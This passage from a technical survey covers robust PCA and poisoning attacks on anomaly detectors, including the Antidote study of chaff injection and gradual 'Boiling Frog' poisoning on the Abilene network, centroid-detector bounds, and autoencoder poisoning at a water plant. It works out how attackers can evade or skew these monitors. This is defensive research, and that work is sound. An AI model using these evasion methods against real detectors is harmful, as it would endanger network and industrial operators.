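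The guarantee requires the number of blocks, L, to be more than twice the number of outliers, so that most blocks are clean. The clean data must be independent draws from one distribution with a finite fourth moment, but the outliers can be anything. With high probability, the expected squared residual on clean data then exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times √(L/N), where N is the number of data points. If a fixed share ε of the data is bad, L must be more than 2εN, so this bound stays above the same constant times √(2ε), however much data the analyst collects.

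More blocks allow more outliers but make each block mean less precise. With 1,000 observations in 40 blocks, 20 false observations (2% of the data) can spoil half of the block means if each falls in a different block. The guarantee applies to the exact minimiser, whereas Paul and colleagues use gradient descent starting from the ordinary PCA directions.

Paul and colleagues compared their method, median-of-means PCA, with principal component pursuit on simulated tables of rank 10 with 500 columns. They added noise between −500 and 500 to √n of the n rows and measured the relative reconstruction error on the clean rows. With 500 rows, the errors were almost equal, at 0.0015 for median-of-means PCA and 0.0016 for principal component pursuit. With 10,000 rows, the error was about 200 times smaller for median-of-means PCA, at 0.00000038 compared with 0.000078. However, the share of bad rows also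 fell from about 4.5% to 1%, and corrupting whole rows violates the assumptions of principal component pursuit.

### When most rows contain a bad cell

Scattered errors can affect most rows even when few cells are bad. If each cell independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that a row of 100 cells contains at least one bad cell is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That share of bad rows exceeds the breakdown point of any row-wise method. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) gives the general formula 1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ for d columns, where ε is the chance that a cell is bad. If 5% of cells are bad, 51% of rows are affected with 14 columns and 97% with 70. In a table of the 49 Sprint links, bad values in 1.4% of cells would be enough to affect half of the rows.

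Median-based PCA is vulnerable to bad cells because each projection combines the cells of a row. Suppose the 100 columns are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and every bad cell is 1,000 too high. Along any single column's axis, 1% of the values are bad, so the MAD stays near 0.7. Along the direction that weights all columns equally, each bad cell shifts its row's projection by 100. Because 63% of the rows contain a bad cell, the MAD rises to about 100. The search would therefore select this direction over any single column, although the clean data vary equally in all directions.

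The spatial median has a similar weakness. Hubert and colleagues show that any estimator of the centre that rotates with the data can break down when only about 1/d of the cells in each of the d columns are bad, or about 1% with 100 columns. An attacker can change one cell in every row so that all the points lie on the same distant plane, which forces the estimated centre onto that plane too. The coordinate-wise median keeps its breakdown point of one half because it treats each column separately.

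Cellwise methods try to identify the bad cells and keep the rest of each row. DetectDeviatingCells, an algorithm that many of them use as a starting point, works as follows:

1. Predict each variable from each of the others with robust regressions.
2. Combine the predictions for each cell.
3. Flag the cell if its actual value is too far from the combined prediction.

This can reveal errors that look normal within their own column. Hubert and colleagues describe a dataset of 297 cars in which a Fiat 500's recorded width was ordinary for cars in general but too small given the car's other features.

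*MacroPCA* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche, 2018) combines two earlier robust methods to handle bad cells, bad rows and missing values together. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) reports that MacroPCA took longer than ROBPCA to compute ten components, but less time than PCA-GRID.

*Robust Principal Components by Casewise and Cellwise Weighting* (2024) describes a later method, cellPCA, which fits the subspace with two robust losses, one for cells and one for rows. Principal component pursuit has no separate loss for rows. Its absolute loss is also unbounded, so even an extremely large residual still influences the fit, according to *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026).

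A method that protects against only bad cells or only bad observations can fail when the data contain both. *Casewise and Cellwise Robust Multilinear Principal Component Analysis* (2025) tested this on observations that are tables or larger arrays, using ROMPCA, a method that protects against both. ROMPCA still performed well with 20% of the cells bad, when almost every observation contained a bad cell. When the simulation included both bad cells and bad observations, ROMPCA generally had the lowest error once the outliers were distinguishable from ordinary data. Standard PCA for arrays and the versions with only one protection did poorly.

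### The methods compared

In the table, "row" means one observation, N is the number of observations, and L is the number of blocks in median-of-means PCA.

| Method | Corruption assumed | Guarantee | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median-based PCA | Fewer than half of the rows | The size of a component stays bounded | Biased directions; scattered bad cells in many columns |
| Principal component pursuit | Cells in random positions | Exact recovery with high probability if the clean table is low-rank and incoherent | Errors that fill whole rows or columns, or repeat a pattern |
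| Outlier pursuit | A small share γ of whole rows | Exact subspace without noise if γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr) | Many coordinated outliers; genuine directions with few observations |
| L1-PCA, maximising absolute projections | Outliers of limited size | None against arbitrarily distant points | One sufficiently distant point |
| Median-of-means PCA | Fewer than half as many bad rows as blocks | Excess squared residual of at most a constant times √(L/N), for the exact minimiser | Bad rows in half of the blocks |
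| MacroPCA and cellPCA | Both bad cells and bad rows | For cellPCA, formulas for the influence of light contamination and for the large-sample distribution | Bad values too close to ordinary ones to identify |

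## Did median-based PCA protect a network monitor whose training data was poisoned?

Median-based PCA partly protected a network monitor in the main test of the idea. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned the training data of the residual detector and compared it with a median-based replacement called ANTIDOTE. At the same level of poisoning, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attacks as ordinary PCA, and the two performed almost equally on clean data. However, the researchers designed their strongest poisoning attack to defeat ordinary PCA, so the test doesn't show how well ANTIDOTE would work against poisoning designed to defeat it. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes the experiments in full.

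### The network and the planned flood

The researchers used traffic from the Abilene network between March and September 2004. Abilene had 12 sites. A flow is the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another, or at the same one, so there were 12 × 12 = 144 flows. The detector receives only the total load on each link. There were 54 links, two for each of the 15 connections (one per direction) plus an entry link and an exit link at every site. A flow crosses 4.5 links on average and adds its full traffic to the load on each one, so each flow has its own direction in the 54-dimensional space of link loads.

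The attacker plans a denial-of-service flood, which disables a victim by sending it more traffic than it can handle, along one of these flows. The detector uses four principal components as its normal subspace and refits them every week. During the training week, the attacker sends extra traffic, known as chaff, along the flow he will later flood. The chaff raises the variance in that flow's direction, so PCA tilts the normal subspace towards it and the flood leaves a smaller residual. The attacker controls either a router at the site where the flow enters or some of that site's customers. He can add traffic, but he cannot delay or discard existing traffic or falsify the load reports.

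Nelson measures how exposed a flow is by its residual rate, the length of the residual that one unit of extra traffic in the flow produces. A flow that crosses four links has a direction vector of length √4 = 2. Its residual rate is 2 if the vector lies wholly outside the normal subspace and 0 if it lies wholly inside.

Nelson computed these rates for all 24 weeks of Abilene data without any poisoning. With ordinary PCA, 99% of the flows had a median rate above 1. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, whose rates were consistently low. An attacker could have flooded either of them without first poisoning the training data. PCA-GRID, the grid-search algorithm for median-based PCA, had high rates on those two flows as well. Its only noticeable weakness was at the Washington site, where both methods were moderately weak.

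For the main experiment, Nelson trained the detectors on one week in August 2004 and tested them on the next. Each week contained 2,016 five-minute readings. He chose these two weeks because ordinary PCA missed the fewest attacks in them, so the starting conditions suited PCA.

The test simulated a flood on every flow in every interval, or 144 × 2,016 = 290,304 floods for each detector. Following a method of Lakhina and colleagues, each flood replaced the flow's real volume with the same large value. The false negative rate is the share of these floods that raised no alarm. Using one size for all flows is unrealistic, because a volume that is extreme on a quiet flow may be less unusual on a busy one. Nelson accepts this because he wants to compare the detectors and measure the effect of poisoning, not find the exact rate for any one flow.

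False alarms were harder to count, since real traffic may contain anomalies that nobody has labelled. Nelson fitted a smooth trend to each flow, treated readings close to the trend as harmless, and counted any alarm on those readings as false.

### Three levels of knowledge

The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the current traffic. In each interval, he randomly adds either a fixed amount of chaff or none.

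The locally informed attacker can see the load on the link where his traffic enters the network. He adds chaff only when that load exceeds a set level, usually its mean. The amount of chaff is the excess raised to a power θ, which he chooses to set the attack's strength. Nelson calls this rule Add-More-If-Bigger.

Timing the chaff this way makes it more effective. Suppose the load is 90 in half the intervals and 110 in the other half, which gives a variance of 100. If the attacker adds 10 units in a random half of the intervals, the variance rises to 125. If he adds them only when the load is 110, the loads become 90 and 120, and the variance rises to 225. Both attacks add 5% to the mean load, but the second adds five times as much variance.

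The globally informed attacker knows the load on every link, including future loads, and can add chaff to any flow. Nelson considers these powers impossible in practice and uses them to find the limits of the attack. The attacker wants to send the largest possible flood δ along his target flow. He has a fixed total amount of chaff and must choose where and when to add it so that PCA, fitted to the poisoned data, gives the flood a residual below the alarm threshold.

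That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Nelson replaces it with a simpler one:

maximise ‖(X + A)R‖², with no negative chaff and a total of at most θ.

X is the centred table of link loads, A is the table of added chaff, and R is the direction of the target flow. The attacker tries to spread the traffic as much as possible in that direction. Nelson derives this form by assuming that normal traffic varies equally along each leading component and not at all in other directions, though he acknowledges that real traffic doesn't satisfy this.

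The solution puts all of the chaff on the links of the target flow, even though adding it to a large flow that already dominates the principal components might seem more effective. The locally informed attacker already adds his chaff to the target flow's links, so his only disadvantage is knowing less about when to add it and how much.

### A new alarm threshold

ANTIDOTE combines PCA-GRID, centred on the spatial median, with a new threshold. The original detector's threshold, the Q-statistic, assumes normally distributed residuals, but the observed residuals had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. This made little difference with ordinary PCA, because the two thresholds were nearly the same. With PCA-GRID, the Q-statistic greatly underestimated the spread of the residuals and would have flagged too much normal traffic.

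The new threshold comes from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of its centre and so has heavier tails than a normal distribution. It has a centre c and a scale b. ANTIDOTE takes c as the median of the squared residuals. Half of a Laplace distribution lies within b ln 2 of its centre, so b is the MAD of the squared residuals divided by ln 2. The value that a share β of the distribution exceeds is then

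c + b ln(1/(2β)).

For β = 0.1%, this puts the threshold about 9.0 MADs above the median, compared with 4.6 for a normal distribution fitted to the same median and MAD.

### Results after one poisoned week

Ordinary PCA missed 3.67% of the floods when its training data were clean. A locally informed attacker who added enough chaff to raise mean traffic on the affected links by 10% increased that rate to 28%. A globally informed attacker increased it to 38% with the same amount of chaff, and to about 90% with enough to raise traffic by 30%. Nelson regards the locally informed attack as the more serious threat, because it needs only one observation point and because a 30% rise in traffic would probably attract attention.

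An earlier version of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gives slightly different figures. It reports that 10% more traffic raised the false negative rate from 4% to 24%, and that 4% more doubled it. It also reports that using more principal components did not help. Extra components enlarge the normal subspace, which leaves smaller residuals, and they can capture the attack's direction as easily as they capture normal traffic.

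ANTIDOTE's false negative rate was about half that of ordinary PCA at any given level of chaff. For the locally informed attack with 10% more traffic, that implies ANTIDOTE missed about 14% of floods, compared with 28% for ordinary PCA. That would still be nearly four times the rate of ordinary PCA on clean data.

A detector's false negative rate depends on its threshold, since an operator can always miss fewer attacks by accepting more false alarms. Nelson therefore also compared the detectors over all possible thresholds, using the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On clean data, ANTIDOTE scored slightly lower than ordinary PCA. With 5% chaff it already scored higher, and above 20% chaff ordinary PCA was close to guessing, while ANTIDOTE remained relatively stable.

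The area under the curve doesn't depend on which threshold the operator picks, so ANTIDOTE's higher score must have come from its median-based centre and directions rather than its Laplace threshold.

With 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE scored higher than ordinary PCA on most of the 144 flows, often by a large margin. On the flows where ordinary PCA scored higher, both detectors were close to perfect.

### No attack was designed for ANTIDOTE

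The globally informed attack did the most damage to ordinary PCA but the least to ANTIDOTE. Nelson explains that its chaff was nearly optimal for deceiving PCA, but not for deceiving a detector that measures spread differently. The uninformed attack was as effective against ANTIDOTE as against ordinary PCA, although its effect was small compared with that of the informed attacks on ordinary PCA.

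Nelson argues that the uninformed attack persists because it splits the readings into two groups. About half shift by the same amount, and no subspace method can easily identify which half is genuine. To see the effect on the MAD, suppose the load on a link is spread evenly between −1 and 1 around its mean, so its MAD is 0.5. If the attacker adds chaff in proportion to the excess whenever the load is above the mean, the MAD rises but never exceeds 1, however much chaff he adds. If he instead adds a large fixed amount θ to a random half of the readings, they form two equal groups and the MAD is about θ/2, which has no upper limit. With chaff in only 40% of the readings, the MAD levels off at about 1.3 as θ grows.

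A 10% increase in traffic is not the same as a contamination fraction of 10%, because both the uninformed and the locally informed attacks alter roughly half of the rows. That is the breakdown point of the MAD, so breakdown-point theory guarantees little about ANTIDOTE's robustness here. ANTIDOTE's success depended largely on the form of the chaff.

The 2009 test therefore shows resistance to particular attacks, but doesn't show resistance to an attacker who adapts to the defence. The optimisation problem for the globally informed attacker uses PCA as the fitting method, and Nelson didn't solve an equivalent problem for PCA-GRID. He lists the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question, though he thinks it unlikely that any poisoning strategy could completely ruin a detector built on robust estimators. The example above suggests that an attacker who knows about the MAD should shift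 half of the readings instead of maximising variance.

Nelson reports that PCA-GRID was the most resilient of several projection-pursuit methods against the same kinds of poisoning. Choosing the defence on this basis may also make the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks.

### Poison that grows each week

Traffic patterns change, so an operator has to retrain the detector regularly. This lets a patient attacker poison it in small steps. Nelson calls the method Boiling Frog, after the folk tale of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly getting hotter.

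1. The detector starts with a subspace fitted to clean data.
2. The attacker adds a small amount of chaff during the next week.
3. The detector discards the readings it flags as anomalous and fits a new subspace to the rest.
4. The attacker adds a little more chaff in the following week, and the cycle repeats until he launches the flood.

The third step is meant to clean the training data, but it uses the same detector that the attacker is poisoning. The chaff accepted each week makes slightly larger chaff look normal the next week.

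Nelson couldn't test this properly on the Abilene data because the traffic changed so much over the six months that ordinary PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without poisoning. Instead, he generated artificial traffic with the same statistical pattern every week. For each flow, he fitted regular cycles with periods between 1.5 hours and seven days, then added random noise and occasional harmless anomalies.

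The attacker increased the mean traffic on the affected links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. After three weeks, ordinary PCA missed 50% of the floods with 5% growth and more than 70% with 15% growth. To make it miss 50% after a single week, the attacker would have had to increase traffic by about 18%. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the gradual attack adds nearly as much traffic by its last week, and its main benefit is that no single increase is conspicuous.

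The filter did little to stop the attack on ordinary PCA. With growth of 1%, 2% or 5%, it rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. With 15%, it rejected a larger share at first, but after a month the subspace was so distorted that the rejection rate fell to the same level.

ANTIDOTE resisted the poisoning much better than ordinary PCA. With growth of 1% or 2%, it still missed fewer than 20% of the floods after ten weeks, whereas ordinary PCA missed more than 50% with 2% growth. The faster attacks, at 5% and 15%, affected ANTIDOTE most after a few weeks and then became less effective. As the chaff grew, ANTIDOTE flagged more of it as abnormal and excluded it from the next week's training data. In the slow attacks, however, the share of chaff it rejected stayed nearly constant at 9%.

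The artificial data support the finding about PCA more strongly than the finding about ANTIDOTE. Nelson argues that unchanging traffic is ideal for PCA, so an attack that succeeds there should also be a threat in practice. This argument does not extend to a successful defence, because on real traffic that changes from week to week, ANTIDOTE would also have to distinguish slow poisoning from ordinary change. This experiment did not test whether it can.

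### Why poisoning can stall

Retraining doesn't always let bias grow without limit. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) mathematically analysed a simpler detector. The detector computes the mean of its training points and raises an alarm if a new point lies more than a radius r from that mean. After accepting a point, it updates the mean. They assumed an attacker who knows the detector and its current state exactly, and who wants to shift the mean far enough for the detector to accept a planned attack.

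The attacker's best move is always to place each false point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. The detector still accepts a point there, and the point moves the mean as far as any single accepted point can.

How far false points can move the detector's mean depends first on how much past data it keeps. If it starts with n points and keeps every new one, i false points can move the mean by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. The number of false points needed therefore grows exponentially with the distance, because each new point counts for less as data accumulates. If the detector instead fixes the weight of its past data at n points, so that it can adapt to new conditions, i false points move the mean by i/n radii, and the number needed grows only in proportion to the distance.

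Kloft and Laskov also considered different ways of choosing which old point to discard. Removing the oldest point or a random one doesn't prevent this steady movement. In simulations, removing the point nearest to the new one also let the mean move at a steady rate, although this rule looks safer because it preserves variety in the memory. The mean moved faster in data with more dimensions.

Those results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. The outcome changes if he supplies only a share ν and the rest is genuine. Suppose he has already moved the mean by D radii. Each false point pushes it a further 1/n of a radius, while each genuine point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

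ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the mean by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long he continues. To move it by D radii, he needs at least a share D/(1 + D) of the data. The table compares the effort needed in the three cases.

| Displacement in radii | False points needed, unlimited memory | False points needed, fixed memory | Share of data needed if the rest is genuine |
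|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11n | 0.1n | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.65n | 0.5n | 33% |
| 1 | 1.7n | n | 50% |
| 3 | 19n | 3n | 75% |

The displacement is limited even though this detector uses an ordinary mean, which has a breakdown point of zero. The alarm radius compensates for this by keeping points far from the current mean out of the training data. Genuine data also pull the mean back more strongly the further it has moved.

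The first version of this result assumes that the detector accepts all genuine points. In reality, moving the mean also moves the accepted region, so some genuine points fall outside it and no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit α on the rate of false alarms. If the rate exceeds α, the detector returns to an earlier safe state and temporarily stops learning. The bound on the expected displacement becomes

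(ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 5% and α = 1%, this is about 0.063 radii, compared with 0.053 when the detector accepts every genuine point. A strict limit on false alarms therefore preserves most of the protection. This version also assumes that the genuine data are symmetric around their centre.

A small displacement can still let through an attack that lies just outside the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on 2,950 real web requests and on exploits from 20 classes. The detector stored 250 requests, and the attacker controlled all new traffic. To hide an exploit, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the stored requests, and in some cases none. The mean moved at about half the theoretical speed, so even the hardest exploit to hide needed a displacement of less than 0.2 radii. According to the formula above, an attacker could hold the mean at that displacement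 with about a sixth of the traffic.

### A neural network in a water plant

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested gradual poisoning on a very different detector and found that such poisoning was hard to achieve. Their detector monitors industrial equipment and retrains periodically on new sensor readings that raised no alarm. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Like PCA, an autoencoder learns the usual relationships between variables, and a large reconstruction error serves the same purpose as a large residual in PCA.

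The attacker knows everything about the detector, including its learned weights and retraining schedule. He controls one or more sensors and can make them report false values, but the plant's controller receives the same values as the detector. In a typical attack, he reports a low water level in a full tank so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. He must poison the training data so that the detector gradually learns to accept this false reading, without causing alarms on normal data.

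Kravchik and Shabtai used two methods to create the poisoned data. The simpler one moves gradually from normal readings towards the planned attack, taking smaller steps whenever the detector raises an alarm. The other traces the training process backwards to calculate how each change to the poisoned data would affect the detector's response to the attack. It was much slower, but could hide larger attacks from the kind of detector that industrial systems normally use.

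On artificial signals that ranged from −1 to 1, the simpler poisoning method could hide attacks of up to 0.4 in the easiest setting. Reaching 0.4 took more poison samples than original training samples, and the number needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. When the detector worked on short overlapping sequences, neither method could hide any significant attack that pushed the signal above its usual maximum. The overlap makes poisoning harder because each false reading appears in several sequences and has to look plausible in all of them.

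The main test used data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten recorded attacks that falsified sensor readings. Most of the false readings lay far outside the normal range, so the researchers tested whether smaller versions of the attacks could succeed. They hid four of the ten, all in reduced form. For one attack on a water-level sensor, the largest deviation they could hide was 0.41, compared with 1.21 in the original, on a scale where normal readings range from 0 to 1.

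Even these successes depended on a weak detector. Three of them disappeared when Kravchik and Shabtai added two related sensors to the model. The fourth needed no poison, because the reduced attack was already below the alarm threshold of 0.2. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1, neither method could hide that attack.

The additional sensors help because physical laws link their readings, so a false water level also has to agree with the flow into the tank and the state of the pumps. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the network's small size may have contributed too, since it had little capacity to learn the attack without disturbing its predictions for normal data. Their experiments show that gradual poisoning can fail even without a median in the detector, when the new data must stay within a strict alarm threshold and fit a large body of genuine observations. They don't prove that the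 detector is secure, because a better search might find poison that theirs missed.

### When bias builds up

The balance that Kloft and Laskov found for continuous updating also applies to weekly retraining. Suppose an operator calculates a new mean each week using only that week's data. The genuine data have a mean of zero, and the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the data, all placed one radius beyond the previous week's mean. If the previous mean was c radii from zero, the new one is ν(c + 1) radii from zero. The table gives this displacement in radii, assuming the detector accepts all genuine data.

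| Attacker's share | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | None |

If a small share of the training data is poisoned, almost all of the damage occurs in the first week, because the genuine data outweigh the bias carried over from earlier weeks. If half of the data are poisoned, the bias grows for several weeks before it levels off. It grows without limit only if no genuine data arrive.

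The Abilene attack was closer to the third row than to the first. The attacker's chaff raised traffic by only a few per cent, but it altered about half of the readings, so there was no large majority of unaltered readings to pull the subspace back. He could also increase the chaff each week, and the poisoned PCA filter accepted nearly all of it. The comparison is loose, since a subspace doesn't move the way a mean does, but it helps to explain why the attack kept getting more effective against ordinary PCA.

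Rejecting genuine data can restart a stalled attack. Suppose the attacker sends 20% of the data, and the shifted detector rejects half of the genuine readings. The attacker's share of the accepted data rises to one third, and the limit on the displacement rises from 0.25 radii to at least 0.5. It may rise further because the genuine readings that survive tend to be those on the attacker's side. Kloft and Laskov's limit on false alarms prevents this by stopping the updates before the detector rejects many genuine readings.

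If the attacker alters well under half of the readings, the median's weekly shift stays bounded even if the filter removes none of them. The mean's shift is bounded only by the filter, which the attacker may already have weakened.

All these limits assume that genuine data keep returning to the same centre. When normal traffic changes, the operator wants the detector to follow it, but a slow attack can look like the same kind of change. Giving the detector a longer memory slows the attacker but also makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes. Returning to a safe state after too many false alarms helps only if the operator saved one before the poisoning began and it still describes normal traffic.

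## How far can an attacker who knows the estimator move it?

An attacker who controls fewer than half of the readings can move a median or a MAD only by a limited amount, but still far enough to change the directions that median-based PCA finds. Nelson left the worst attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question. For normally distributed data, though, one can calculate how far false readings can move the median and the MAD, and from that how far they can turn a fitted direction.

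### The largest shift of the median

Suppose the genuine values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and false values make up a fraction ε of a very large sample. To raise the median as far as possible, the attacker places every false value above it. Half of the sample then lies below the new median, b, and all of that half is genuine. If Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution below b, then

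(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, so b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

Loh (2023) derives the same formula in *Robust statistics*. The median moves by 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 10%, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%, and the shift grows without bound as ε approaches one half.

At ε = 20%, any false value above 0.32 has the same effect, so a filter that removes only extreme values would not stop this attack.

The influence function gives a quicker but lower estimate. For the median it never exceeds about 1.25, so the estimated worst-case shift is about 1.25ε. Loh cites a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues that such estimates are quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. At ε = 12.5%, the estimate for the median is 0.16 and the true worst case is 0.18. At 25%, the estimate is 0.31 and the true worst case is 0.43. At 40%, the estimate is only about half the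 true value.

No other estimator of the centre that shifts with the data has a smaller worst-case error than the median. Loh compares two contaminated versions of the same clean distribution, one symmetric around b and the other around −b. The two have the same shape, so any such estimator must give answers exactly 2b apart, and is therefore wrong by at least b on one of them.

In *A characterization of the neighborhoods defined by certain special capacities*, Ando and Kimura (2002) prove that the median remains the best choice under a wider family of contamination models, including one where the attacker can also delete genuine values. If the attacker removes a fraction ε of the values from below the centre and adds the same amount above it, the median moves by Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), which is 0.25 at ε = 10%, 0.52 at 20% and 1.28 at 40%.

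### Stretching and shrinking the MAD

An attacker can push the MAD in either direction. To stretch it, he places half of the false values far out on each side, which leaves the median at 0. The stretched MAD, m, is the distance within which half of the sample lies, and only genuine values lie that close:

(1 − ε)(2Φ(m) − 1) = 1/2, so m = Φ⁻¹((3 − 2ε)/(4(1 − ε))).

To shrink the MAD, he places all the false values at the centre, where they count towards the half that lies within m:

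(1 − ε)(2Φ(m) − 1) + ε = 1/2, so m = Φ⁻¹((3 − 4ε)/(4(1 − ε))).

Ando and Kimura prove that no other contamination makes the MAD smaller than this. At ε = 20%, the two formulas give 0.89 and 0.49, compared with 0.67 for clean data, so the attacker can multiply the MAD by 1.32 or by 0.72. Putting all the distant values on one side raises the larger factor to 1.38, because the median also moves.

The table gives these limits for an attacker who adds false values without deleting genuine ones. The last column divides the stretched MAD by the shrunken one.

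| False share ε | Shift of the median, in standard deviations | MAD shrunk by a factor of | MAD stretched by a factor of | Stretched ÷ shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.31 | 2.05 | 6.6 |

### Exchanging two components

Median-based PCA ranks directions by their MAD, so an attacker can use the same false readings to shrink it along one axis and stretch it along another. Suppose the genuine data have a standard deviation of s along the x-axis and 1 along the y-axis, with s greater than 1, so the first component should be the x-axis. The attacker places all the false readings at x = 0, half far up the y-axis and half far down it. At ε = 20%, the MAD along x falls to 0.49s and the MAD along y rises to 0.89. The y-axis then ranks above the x-axis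 if s is less than 0.89/0.49, or about 1.8. At ε = 10%, the limit on s is about 1.3.

This comparison covers only the two axes, but the method searches all directions. Very distant readings increase the MAD in every direction except exactly along x, including directions a fraction of a degree away from it. The search picks one of these because the genuine data still vary most there, so the attack reverses the ranking of the two axes but hardly changes the result.

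False readings close to the centre do more damage. Suppose s = 1.5 and the attacker places a fifth of all readings at x = 0 and y = ±0.88. The MAD is then 0.88 along y and 0.73 along x. In any direction in between, the false readings project to less than 0.88, so the MAD is also below 0.88. The search therefore chooses exactly the y-axis, an error of 90 degrees. The attack works for any s below the same limit of about 1.8.

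These readings lie within one standard deviation of the centre on both axes, so no distance-based outlier test would flag them. However, the attacker has to place them precisely. At y = ±2, the fitted direction is only 37 degrees from the x-axis, and at y = ±5 it is 15 degrees.

The readings at ±0.88 leave a variance of 1.8 along x and less than 1 along y, so ordinary PCA still finds the x-axis. But a single reading that is distant enough can turn ordinary PCA away from the x-axis, however large the gap between the components. If one of n readings is at height t on the y-axis, it is enough that t exceeds √(n(s² − 1)). With 1,000 readings, this threshold is about 35 for s = 1.5 and 315 for s = 10.

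### What a larger gap prevents

If the spreads differ by more than the limit, an attacker with symmetric false readings cannot fully swap the two components, but he can still turn the first one partway. He puts his readings in two equal clusters on opposite sides of the centre, along the direction he wants the method to find. At ε = 20%, these clusters can multiply the MAD in that direction by up to 1.32, while the MAD along x falls to 0.72 of its original value. The method can therefore accept any direction whose true standard deviation is more than 55% of that along x.

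At an angle θ from the x-axis, the true standard deviation is √(s² cos² θ + sin² θ). When s is very large, this is almost s cos θ, so the attacker can choose any angle whose cosine is above 0.55, up to about 57 degrees. The table gives the largest turn for smaller values of s.

| True ratio of spreads, s | 1% false readings | 10% false readings | 20% false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17° | 59° | 90° |
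| 2.5 | 14° | 44° | 66° |
| 5 | 13° | 41° | 58° |
| 10 | 12° | 40° | 57° |

The gap therefore matters as much as the breakdown point, which is one half in every cell of the table. Raising the ratio from 1.5 to 2.5 prevents a complete exchange when 20% of the readings are false, and it reduces the turn considerably. Widening the gap beyond that helps little, and the turn shrinks much further only if a smaller share of the readings is false.

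Even a small turn can weaken a detector if the gap is large. Suppose s = 10 and 1% of the readings are false. With the correct direction, the residuals of genuine readings have a standard deviation of 1. After a turn of 12 degrees, part of the large variation along x appears in the residuals, and their standard deviation rises to about 2.3. If the operator sets the alarm threshold from these residuals, the threshold and the size of attack that can pass below it both more than double.

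These examples have only two dimensions. With more, an attacker has more directions in which to add bias.

### Small changes to every reading

So far, the attacker has controlled a minority of the readings. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, consider an attacker who has access to the whole database and can alter every reading slightly. The usual contamination model doesn't cover this, because it limits how many readings the attacker changes but not how far he moves them. If he alters every reading by a thousandth of a standard deviation, the data hardly change, but the contamination fraction is 100%, above any breakdown point, so the theory gives no guarantee.

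Lai and Bayraktar instead limit the total size of the changes. In one version, the root-mean-square change may not exceed η. They measure an estimator's sensitivity by how far the attacker can move it, divided by η, as η shrinks to zero.

The mean has a sensitivity of 1. To move it by η, the attacker adds η to every value. Lai and Bayraktar prove that this is the lowest sensitivity possible among M-estimators, a broad class of estimators of the centre. Huber's estimator limits the influence of values beyond a chosen distance from the centre. Its sensitivity is 1/√β, where β is the share of values within that distance, so it is 1.12 when β is 80%. A mean that leaves out the top and bottom 10% of the values also has a sensitivity of 1.12.

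Lai and Bayraktar's formula gives the median of an odd number N of values a sensitivity of √N, or about 32 for 1,001 values. The median depends only on the middle value, so the attacker puts all of the allowed change into that value instead of spreading it over all the data. Lai and Bayraktar acknowledge that their measure covers only vanishingly small changes. Under larger changes, the middle value soon reaches its neighbour, and the attacker then has to move both.

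With a larger budget, the median is still easier to move than the mean. Suppose the budget η is 0.1 standard deviations in a large normal sample. The attacker can move the mean by 0.1 standard deviations, but can move the median by 0.42 standard deviations by raising the 16% of values just above the centre to that point.

How far the attacker can move the estimate depends on whether the budget limits each change or only the average change. If he can change each value by at most 0.1, he cannot move either the mean or the median by more than 0.1. A limit on each value therefore protects the median much better than a limit on the average change.

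Lai and Bayraktar find a similar pattern for measures of spread. With a root-mean-square budget, the least sensitive estimator in their class uses squared values, as the standard deviation does. Ordinary PCA therefore depends on the estimators, the mean and the standard deviation, that are hardest to move with many small changes but easiest with one large change.

The two kinds of robustness conflict, but an estimator can have some of each. Lai and Bayraktar set a ceiling on the influence of any outlier, then derive the estimator of the centre that is least sensitive to small changes within that limit. It treats values in the middle much as the mean does and caps the influence of values far out in the tails. Raising the ceiling lowers the sensitivity towards 1. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation* (2019) extends the analysis to several parameters at once, including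 those of a linear regression, and finds the same trade-off.

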